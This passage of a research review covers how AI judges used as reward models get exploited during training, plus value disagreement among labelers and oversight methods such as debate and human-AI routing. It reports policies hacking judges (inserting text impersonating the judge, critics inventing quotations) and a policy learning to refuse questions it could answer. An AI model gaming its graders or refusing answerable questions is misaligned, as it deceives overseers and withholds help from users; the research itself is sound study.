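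A judge's rewards can become misleading before the policy surpasses the judge. Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1 by ordinary measures. In Wang's experiments, the judge was about 16 times the size of the 0.5B policy, yet its acceptance rate rose from 60 to 88 percent while the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 30 percent.

One reason is that the policy can exploit any single kind of answer the judge gets wrong, so the judge has to grade every kind correctly. Training also gives the policy many attempts. Wang's policies wrote 64 answers per step, and the 0.5B policy needed only about 1,650 graded answers to get the 3B judge halfway to accepting every wrong answer.

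A judge's rewards can keep improving a policy for a while after the policy surpasses the judge. In the ordinary RLAIF runs that Kenton and colleagues compared with debate training, the judge could solve about 67 percent of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and reached about 73 percent before its accuracy declined.

Whether the judge can still tell the current policy's better answers from its worse ones matters more than which model is stronger overall. Developers may need to collect human labels before the policy surpasses the judge, and the judge may still provide some useful training afterward.

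### When rejected answers change the policy

Wrong rejections can harm a policy too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) did 814 training runs with policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which could answer a factual question or say that they didn't know. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned 0, and saying "I don't know" earned 0.5. With a lenient judge, the policies learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

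One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training against this judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98 percent of the held-out questions about former states whose capitals it had known before. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model gave the correct capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

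To find the cause, the researchers set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and left the rest of the 750 training questions unchanged. In the milder of two versions, the policy refused 5 percent of questions about the capitals of former states when the twelve answers were accepted. When they were wrongly rejected, the policy generalized from those verdicts and refused 90 percent.

Ordinary monitoring would probably miss this, because the policy's accuracy and overall refusal rate were about the same as with an equally strict judge that made its extra rejections at random. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Policies trained on their vote refused 85 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals they had known.

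Mistakes about individual facts were much less harmful. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy usually repeated the mistake only on that question. On training questions, judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Preferences about the form of an answer, however, did carry over to new questions. For example, rewarding long answers led to longer answers on these questions in all eight runs.

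A judge's mistakes therefore seem most dangerous when they follow a pattern that the policy can recognize. Even when trained with the answer key, the policies learned very little about new questions. Another method used no outside knowledge and rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers. On average, it did about as well as the answer key, and Yue and Vance estimate that a knowledgeable judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than it did. More human labels on scattered facts would probably have added little in this setting, but correcting the twelve verdicts on former states would have prevented a large loss.

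### A judge that stayed close to the truth

A policy does not always learn to hack its judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge had about half the calibration error of a conventional judge built on the same model, and its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training on the answer key gave 76.9 percent, and random rewards gave 72.8.

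This required a large judge, with about 26 billion parameters to the policy's 1.7 billion. Its developers had trained it to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They asked the judge whether each answer was correct, once with the options in each order, and averaged the two results. They then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and kept that adjustment fixed while training the policy.

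The judge was less reliable on hard problems, where a developer most needs it to identify new correct answers. When the policy trained only on problems that it mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 but the true accuracy was 0.17. The policy reached 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent when it trained on the same problems with the answer key, although the difference could be due to chance.

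A fixed calibration may also fail when the subject changes. When the judge gave programming answers a probability above 0.9, only 74 percent of them were correct. Another 100 labeled programming answers reduced its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Even this judge needed some gold labels for a new subject, though far fewer than training a reward model would take.

Something other than good calibration may have prevented hacking. The conventional judge also gave average rewards below the policy's true accuracy, and its policy reached 75.5 percent, not significantly different from the calibrated judge's result. Wang also calibrated each judge on the policies' initial answers, and the policies still fooled most of them. The judge's large advantage over the policy and the short run of 100 steps may have mattered more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the sharp rise in gold scores came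 only after at least 700 steps.

FuturixAI, a company, developed the calibrated judge, and its researchers also ran the tests, using one training run for each reward. Their results don't establish how long a frozen judge can stay this reliable.

### Predicting judge hacking before training

If developers could predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit, they could check those first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that a policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. They call the resulting risk exposure:

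exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate for the pattern

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If one pattern appears in 2 percent of them and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, it earns about 3.1 rewards per step. If another appears in 1 percent and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, it earns about 2.3. The policy is likely to exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

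The researchers tested this with a 1.5B policy, seven judges and 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six. In one comparison, the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. The policy exploited the judge with 97.9 percent accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, and the judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three.

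These judges had the correct reference answer. References greatly improved judges' accuracy in *No Free Labels*, but they evidently don't always protect a judge once a policy is trained against it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most of a policy's answers to a prompt are correct, one more accepted answer earns little extra credit. When nearly all the answers fail, an exploit that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in the group, so training reinforces it strongly. The researchers calculated that an exploit earned about 2.6 times as much credit on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

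The main limitation is that the researchers had to put the patterns into the policy. The original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without this preparation no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exposure also did not reliably predict what happened after the first exploit. When the researchers blocked the winning pattern in two runs, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later with a different one. Fixing the flaws that an audit finds may therefore delay exploitation less than a developer expects.

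Hacking that consists of ordinary mistakes is harder to predict. Wang screened eight predictors and chose the one that best matched the depth of hacking in earlier runs. On three new judges, that predictor ranked two of the three pairs correctly, while the simpler AUC ranked all three correctly. A random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six, so this test is too small to show which measure is better.

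Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict when hacking would take over in programming tasks whose automated tests had known loopholes. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs with a small model, then used it to predict the step at which at least half of a larger model's answers would exploit a loophole. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same training plan. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, as well as the initial rate of hacking. A problem order chosen with the simulator let a policy train almost twice as long before hacking took over.

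This method needs a way to detect hacking automatically. A known loophole in a program can be detected this way, but a fluent solution with a wrong plan looks like a correct one until someone checks it. On open-ended tasks, a developer would need human labels just to measure how often the judge was wrong.

Developers of large models also check for hacking after training begins. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a family of open models from Xiaomi, explains that screening can miss shortcuts that the policy discovers as it changes. The developers therefore audited the policy's work throughout training and gave zero reward to confirmed cases of hacking. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of recorded attempts, though that figure excludes any hacking the checks missed.

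## Disagreements about values

A man tells a chatbot that he waited an hour before calling an ambulance for his father, who died of a stroke, and asks whether calling sooner would have helped. One answer says that it might well have, because stroke treatment usually works better the sooner it starts. Another offers condolences, reminds him that he acted on what he knew at the time, and adds that nobody can be sure what difference the hour made. People who compare these answers may disagree because they are careless, lack knowledge, or have different values. A more capable judge can reduce the first two causes of disagreement, but it cannot resolve a difference in values.

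### Three sources of disagreement

A careless labeler might stop reading the gentle answer after the condolences, or click the wrong button, and would probably choose differently on a second try. An uninformed labeler might think an hour makes no difference after a stroke and reject the blunt answer as false. Reading about the treatment would change that labeler's mind.

Two stroke specialists, however, might agree on every fact in both answers and still choose differently. One thinks a direct question deserves a direct reply, and the other thinks the man needs comfort more than information this week. More care or more facts would not resolve this, so they disagree about values. A very capable judge might predict how many people would side with each specialist, but that prediction would not make either of them wrong.

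Some disagreements seem to be about values but come from a missing fact about the user. If the man had written that he wanted the truth however painful, both specialists might have chosen the blunt answer. No judge can tell from his message whether he wants that, but the policy could ask him.

### An item that splits people 60 to 40

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the gentle answer and 40 percent prefer the blunt one, and all of them are careful and well informed. Two people chosen at random agree when both prefer the same answer:

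0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If 60 percent of people prefer a gentle answer and 40 percent prefer a blunt one, a judge that always picks the gentle answer agrees with a random person 60 percent of the time. Two random people agree only 52 percent of the time, so the judge beats human agreement even though the minority's view never affects its labels. The same happens at any uneven split, because the human agreement rate is a weighted average of the two shares and so is always lower than the majority's share. A policy trained on these labels learns to give everyone the gentle answer, including the 40 percent who prefer the blunt one.

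Now suppose opinion changes, so that only 45 percent prefer the gentle answer.

| Agreement with a random person | Opinion is 60/40 | Opinion is 45/55 |
|---|---|---|
| Another random person | 52% | 50.5% |
| Frozen judge that always picks the gentle answer | 60% | 45% |
| Frozen judge that picks the gentle answer 60 percent of the time | 52% | 49% |

The frozen judge gives the same labels with the same confidence as before, so a developer who looks only at the judge and the policy won't notice the change. Only new human judgments can reveal it. The agreement rate is a poor way to detect it if the judge's labels are mixed. In the last row, for example, agreement falls by only three points.

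The original rates of 52 and 60 percent would also arise if the gentle answer were simply correct and each labeler recognized this 60 percent of the time. The judge would then be right every time, and ignoring the minority would do no harm. So a developer cannot tell from agreement rates alone whether a judge is filtering out mistakes or overruling people with different values. For cases where the variety of views matters, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their replacement test, which fails a judge that makes a panel agree either much more or much less than people do.

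### Why labelers disagree in practice

Measurements of disagreement often mix the three sources. In an early example, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups compare answers from a Chinese language model. The "experts" were a company's own trained annotators, and the external annotators came from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) on 70 percent of 209 pairs. An AI labeler built mainly on GPT-4 then judged 85 pairs and matched the experts on 64 percent and the external annotators on 44 percent.

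The researchers chose the 85 pairs mainly from cases where the human groups had disagreed, so those two figures don't describe ordinary pairs. It is also unclear from them why GPT-4 was closer to the experts. The prompts included math, logic and tables, so the experts may have caught errors that the public missed. But GPT-4 may also have shared conventions that the experts learned during several rounds of training.

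*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why people disagree, using two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair of answers. On 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

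| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences, not labelers' mistakes. That is plausible, though they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the labelers. When a request is ambiguous, part of the disagreement also comes from a missing fact about the user.

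The tested AI judge's verdicts mostly did not reflect disagreement among people. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 74 percent of the pairs that divided people and 73 percent of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner for 57 percent of the divisive pairs and 65 percent of the others. When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent.

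Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested whether people and models see the same qualities in an answer but weigh them differently. They had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. Yet all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers found the other plan more insightful. Across the dataset, when two of these 19 judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86 percent of the attribute comparisons.

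People showed the same pattern when seven raters compared 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. Two raters agreed on the winner 58 percent of the time but on the attributes 93 percent of the time. The pairs were few and hand-picked, so these figures don't estimate how common such disagreement is. But they suggest that people can see the same differences between two answers and still disagree about which is better.

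However, when two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66 percent of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64 percent on factual accuracy, compared with 92 percent on harmfulness. Some apparent differences in priorities were therefore probably mistakes by one of the judges, which a more capable judge could correct.

### Whose views a judge reproduces

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with groups of people who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. It compared the full distribution of ratings because an average can hide disagreement. For example, four men and four women gave the same average rating to a comment criticizing laws about women's bodies. The men all chose one of two ratings near the middle of the scale, while two women found the comment not offensive at all,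 one chose the midpoint, and one found it very offensive.

Without instructions about whose view to take, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, were closer to White raters than to Black raters by an average amount equivalent to moving more than a third of the model's probability by one step on the scale. This gap was about half as large for instruction-tuned models. The models came almost equally close to men and women.

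*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compared models' and people's views of what is reasonable, also found the models' views closer to those of White and more educated respondents. It found them closer to those of men and older people too. The differences on single questions could be small, but they added up across the full set.

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to answer as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti and colleagues tried this with profiles that gave one or two traits, such as a rater's race and age. The profiles moved instruction-tuned judges closer to majority groups and further from minority ones, so the average effect across all groups seemed small. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, where two-trait profiles did more harm than one-trait profiles. Larger models had the same problem but base models did not, so the researchers suspect instruction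 tuning is a cause.

The models had at most 70 billion parameters and rated short texts, so a newer judge might simulate people better. A developer would still need labels from a group to check whether the judge simulates that group accurately. Labels pooled across groups can hide a failure, as they did for the three judges that passed AltRA-Test overall but failed it among Latinx raters.

Group differences also affect which model a developer would choose. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the responses. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Among a representative sample of Americans, the most popular model was the first choice only 45 percent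 of the time when shown with up to three others.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 Americans pick one model for everyone, based on their average ratings. When all 100 were White, their choice tended to suit the population as a whole better than the choice of a representative 100 did, but it suited non-White people less well, which the overall average doesn't show, as with the 60/40 item.

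### Judges that predict how people divide

A judge can estimate how divided people are over an answer instead of naming a winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a mean and a variance. An answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 and one that half of people rate 1 and the other half rate 5 have the same mean, but the second has a much higher variance.

On MultiPref, this model predicted people's choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model, at about 66 percent, but was better at recognizing disagreement. Given a pair that strongly divided people and one that did not, it identified the divisive pair 62 percent of the time. The ordinary model did so 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is too small for a developer to trust the model's classification of any single pair.

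Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained language models to reproduce the distribution of human labels. The main part of their training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the judge's probabilities equal the shares of people choosing each label:

loss = sum over labels of: share of people × ln(share of people / judge's probability)

On the 60/40 item, a judge that gives the gentle answer a probability of 95 percent has a loss of about 0.56, while one that gives it 55 percent has a loss of 0.005. The researchers add varying amounts of ordinary training on the majority label, which makes learning more stable. They report that the resulting judges matched human judgments better than both GPT-4o and judges trained on the majority label alone.

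A judge trained this way needs several labels for each item, and even then the observed split can be far from the true one. If opinion is 60/40, five labelers will split three to two for the majority only 35 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues allow for this by training the judge on the least favorable distribution close to the observed one. This makes the judge less sensitive to chance variation in the labels, but it cannot recover the views of people who were not asked. Their experiments provide little evidence about values, because two of the four datasets concern the logical relation between sentences.

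Even if a judge perfectly predicts how people split between two answers, the developer must still decide how to handle the disagreement. If 60% of people prefer a gentle answer and 40% prefer a blunt one, and the reward is the share who prefer each answer, training will push the policy toward the gentle answer every time, just as it would with a judge that ignored the minority. To avoid this, the developer could remove divisive pairs from training, have the policy ask users what they want, or offer different versions to different people. The predicted split can help the developer find cases that need such a decision, but it does not determine which option is fair.

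### When no answer expresses a view

Labelers can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their religious faith, and others a secular one. If the policy writes two secular replies, a religious labeler can only choose the better of those.

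Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four replies to everyday prompts. Three of the four replies to each prompt expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies leaned almost entirely toward secular values and individual self-expression. By the researchers' measure, the models' replies covered only 41 percent of the participants' preferences.

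Generating more answers in the usual way helped little. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent.

Re-anchoring relies on the current policy's answers, so labels from a representative group of people won't reveal a preference for religious comfort if the policy never offers any. A developer therefore needs to have the policy write deliberately different answers for some pairs.

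The choice of answers also affected what a model could learn. The researchers tried to train Llama models toward particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. Fine-tuning on independently written answers barely changed the models, but those fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment tested whether the models could learn a given preference, not whether people liked the outcome.

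The researchers used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinions differ on a particular prompt. Most preference datasets can't show this because they have only one label per pair.

### Telling a change in values from a change in the sample

Suppose new labels favor the gentle answer only 45 percent of the time, down from 60. People's values may have changed, but so may the answers or the labelers. For example, suppose 80 percent of one group prefers the gentle answer and 30 percent of another does. A pool with 60 percent of its members from the first group will favor the gentle answer 60 percent of the time:

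0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

If only 30 percent of the next pool comes from that group, the share falls to 45 percent:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

New labels can differ from old ones because the labelers have different backgrounds, even if nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, a developer can recruit people with backgrounds similar to the original labelers' and have them relabel some of the old pairs. If the answers and instructions are the same, a large difference probably reflects a change in preferences. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten points, which is enough to distinguish 45 percent from a well-established 60 percent. Whether a split among labelers should itself prompt more labeling is a separate question.

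A developer cannot use PRISM to estimate how fast such preferences change, because Kirk and colleagues collected all of its ratings within one month in late 2023. The case for repeated labeling therefore rests more on the possibility of change than on a measured rate. Repeated labeling will probably be needed more for subjects on which public opinion changes quickly than for questions such as whether a recipe is easy to follow.

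Updating the judge might not take many labels. Cao and colleagues kept four judges' attribute comparisons fixed and used new labels only to learn how much weight to give each attribute. With 256 labels from each of 17 data sources, the judges' agreement with the reference labels rose by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same number of labels did worse for all four judges, but fine-tuning on the full training data did better for three of them.

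If people still see the same differences between answers but care about them differently, changing the weights could be enough. The test of this used differences between datasets, not changes in one population over time. Reweighting also produces only one set of weights for each target, so a developer who fits them to everyone's labels will still favor the majority.

### The argument from authority

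The arguments for fresh labels so far have been about accuracy, since the judge may be wrong or out of date about what people prefer. Another argument is that people should keep deciding even if a judge can predict their choices perfectly. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll would not replace an election, because citizens use elections to make decisions, not just to measure opinion.

The argument depends on there being no correct answer that a judge could know better. Greater knowledge gives a judge a good claim to settle a disagreement about a drug's dose, but not one between people who understand the facts and disagree about how candid a chatbot should be with a grieving man. The people who have to live with the policy's answers do have a claim to settle that kind of disagreement, and it doesn't weaken as models become more capable. Kirk and colleagues defend participation partly as a matter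 of justice, and write that effective participation "requires being asked and being heard".

Developers can reply that their written principles already contain the human decision, that the judge applies them much as a court applies a statute, and that people can change them at any time. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lets the model choose what to emphasize and frame it with compassion, but not mislead people. This rules out telling the grieving man that an earlier call could not have helped, but it doesn't clearly decide between the blunt answer and a gentle one that is true but less direct.

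The judge then has to settle any trade-offs the principles leave open. Cao and colleagues found that listing criteria gives a developer little control over how a judge weighs them. When they gave judges the six attributes that counted most toward the reference labels, one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, agreed with those labels more often, but the weights implied by its choices moved further from the weights that fit the labels. People therefore need to check how a judge applies the principles as well as write them. Published principles also have only the authority of whoever adopted them, usually a company at present.

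A developer could address that last problem by inviting the public to help write the principles, as Anthropic did in its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project. One principle can cover millions of answers, and people can discuss it together instead of each comparing pairs of answers alone. This seems a better way to settle broad questions about candor or refusal than inferring a rule from scattered preference labels.

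But people's general principles may not match their choices in particular cases. PRISM's participants first rated how important various qualities were to them, then rated the same qualities in real conversations. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, although Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may partly explain this. Someone might endorse candor in a survey and still prefer the gentle answer after reading the man's message. Neither choice should automatically override the other, so before people adopt a principle, a developer should show them what it means for actual answers.

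Critics of human labeling can also point out that labelers don't represent the public. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that only 115 people supplied the comparisons in HH-RLHF. PRISM has a much broader sample, but its participants all speak English and are still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Labelers often follow a company's instructions, and Kirk and colleagues note that they don't usually share in the profits from the models they help train. A crowdworker's label therefore doesn't carry public authority just because a person gave it.

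This is a good objection to treating any human label as a democratic decision, but it doesn't justify letting an AI judge decide instead, because the judge may have learned its preferences from the same unrepresentative people. It would be better to recruit more representative labelers, as Community Alignment tries to do with balanced samples, and to report how labels differ between groups before combining them.

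Some preferences would be poor guides even with better sampling. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may want things that harm them, such as chatbots that seem human, or things that conflict with other people's interests. Unlike a majority vote on each pair of responses, a public decision about principles can set limits on such preferences.

The authority argument therefore supports public control over the principles and over how a judge weighs them, but it doesn't require people to label every new batch of answers. For the grieving man, the public might first decide how candid a chatbot should be with someone who has just lost a parent. A representative panel could then compare the chatbot's actual answers and check that the judge's choices follow that decision.

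## Assisted judging and formal checks as other anchors

A panel of ordinary people can decide how candid a chatbot should be with a grieving man, but it can't tell whether a forty-page proof is correct. If the AI judge can't either, more labels from that panel won't help. The developer can try to make the answer easier to judge, for example by having another model criticize it, or use a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor, human or model, reliably judge a stronger model. The main candidates all still need people, though not always to label answers.

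### Debate as a training method

In a debate, one model answers a question and a second argues that the answer is wrong. A judge that would have missed an error may recognize it once the second model points it out, just as an executive who forgot about the works council might see the problem as soon as somebody mentions it.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, learned to solve problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. All the problems had answer keys, but the main runs used them only to measure results.

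The same policy played both solver and critic under different prompts. The solver reasoned privately and then wrote a solution, and the critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic could therefore gain only by getting the judge to reject the answer, even when the answer was right.

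Without a critic, the policy soon hacked the judge. It learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and was doing this about 90 percent of the time when training was only 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

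| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only two points, and the researchers consider the stability more important. That is reasonable, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. Debate was slower, however, because only half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

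The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique can't always explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

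Another of their experiments tested whether a critic that can recognize errors can also persuade the judge. The policy learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. This is a problem for debate, which works only if true criticism is more persuasive than false criticism.

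### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critique helped more. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

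The extra round didn't make the debate more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal.

The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it graded each solution separately, so comparing answers was not a substitute for debate. This result matters beyond mathematics because preference training usually relies on such comparisons.

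Every problem in the experiment had a definite answer, so the results don't show that debate works where values are at stake. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. A critic could call the blunt answer to the grieving man cruel and the gentle one evasive, and the verdict would depend on how the judge weighs kindness against candor. Debate might still bring out a fact that both sides should consider.

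Debate doesn't require a human to label each answer, but developers need some gold labels to find out whether it is working. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that their word limits protected accuracy because they had an answer key. Strategy memos have no answer key, so the same test would require experts.

### Dividing the work by confidence

People and models can also judge separately, each taking the answers they are better at judging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Careful human raters supplied gold labels for whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave its verdict on each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched the most common one. People recruited online also rated every sentence.

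| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences where AI confidence was at most 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate overall but more accurate where the AI was unsure. The gain from dividing the work is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

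280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. Only 15 percent of the sentences need human raters, but the developer also needs gold labels to set the cutoff and to check that it still works as the policy changes. No one reviews the sentences on which the AI is confident but wrong.

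A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. The combined vote of three people was right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The vote was right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, so a perfect router, which always picks the correct source when there is one, would reach 78.0 percent.

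Real routers achieved almost none of that gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model, even the routing rule chosen because it did best on the test items was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. A router has to detect when the model is wrong, and the models' stated confidence was an unreliable guide, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

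The study still gives a good reason to collect human judgments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. A person is therefore more likely than a second model to catch what the first model missed, though nobody yet has a reliable way to tell when to believe that person.

### Helping people without leading them

Instead of dividing the work, a developer can show raters what a model has found. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

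Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of assistance. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. Giving raters this evidence on the low-confidence sentences raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. To produce that gain, the raters must have been right on about 85 percent of those sentences instead of 71.

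As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to retest the assistance when either the raters or the policy changes.

Shi and colleagues tested two other forms of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

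| Human accuracy on items the model got wrong | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the models got right, the same assistance raised human accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 points. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 percent with Sonnet's and 64.5 percent with Gemini's, but people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. A developer who tracked only average accuracy would miss this loss. On unsafe plans by AI agents, human accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

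On a dataset about deception by models, Sonnet's top candidate answer was sometimes wrong while another candidate shown to raters was right. Raters who chose one of the candidates in these cases picked the right one only 11 percent of the time, though a random choice would have been right at least a third of the time. Sonnet probably gave more convincing reasons for the wrong answers.

These results don't rule out that better assistance could help. The researchers describe their comparisons as observational, and their assistants had no web search on the factual datasets, while the comparison models did. But two studies with human participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found no overall advantage from the assistance they tested, even when people could search the internet freely. Those participants probably knew nothing relevant that the model didn't. Bowman and colleagues had earlier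 found that people consulting a model did better than either the people or the model alone, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on what people can contribute.

Critiques can also go to the policy instead of a human rater. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticized a stronger one's solutions to AIME problems, and the stronger model revised them. The weaker model solved only 40 percent of the problems itself, yet its critiques raised the stronger model's score from 71.7 to 75 percent. If the score covers the 60 problems set in 2024 and 2025, the gain is two problems. This is weak evidence that a critic can be useful without being able to solve the problem.

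### Using comparisons to repair the training data

Suppose the labelers remain unreliable despite all this help. A developer can still choose what to do with their comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, argue for using them to correct the demonstrations from which the policy first learned. Their method has five steps:

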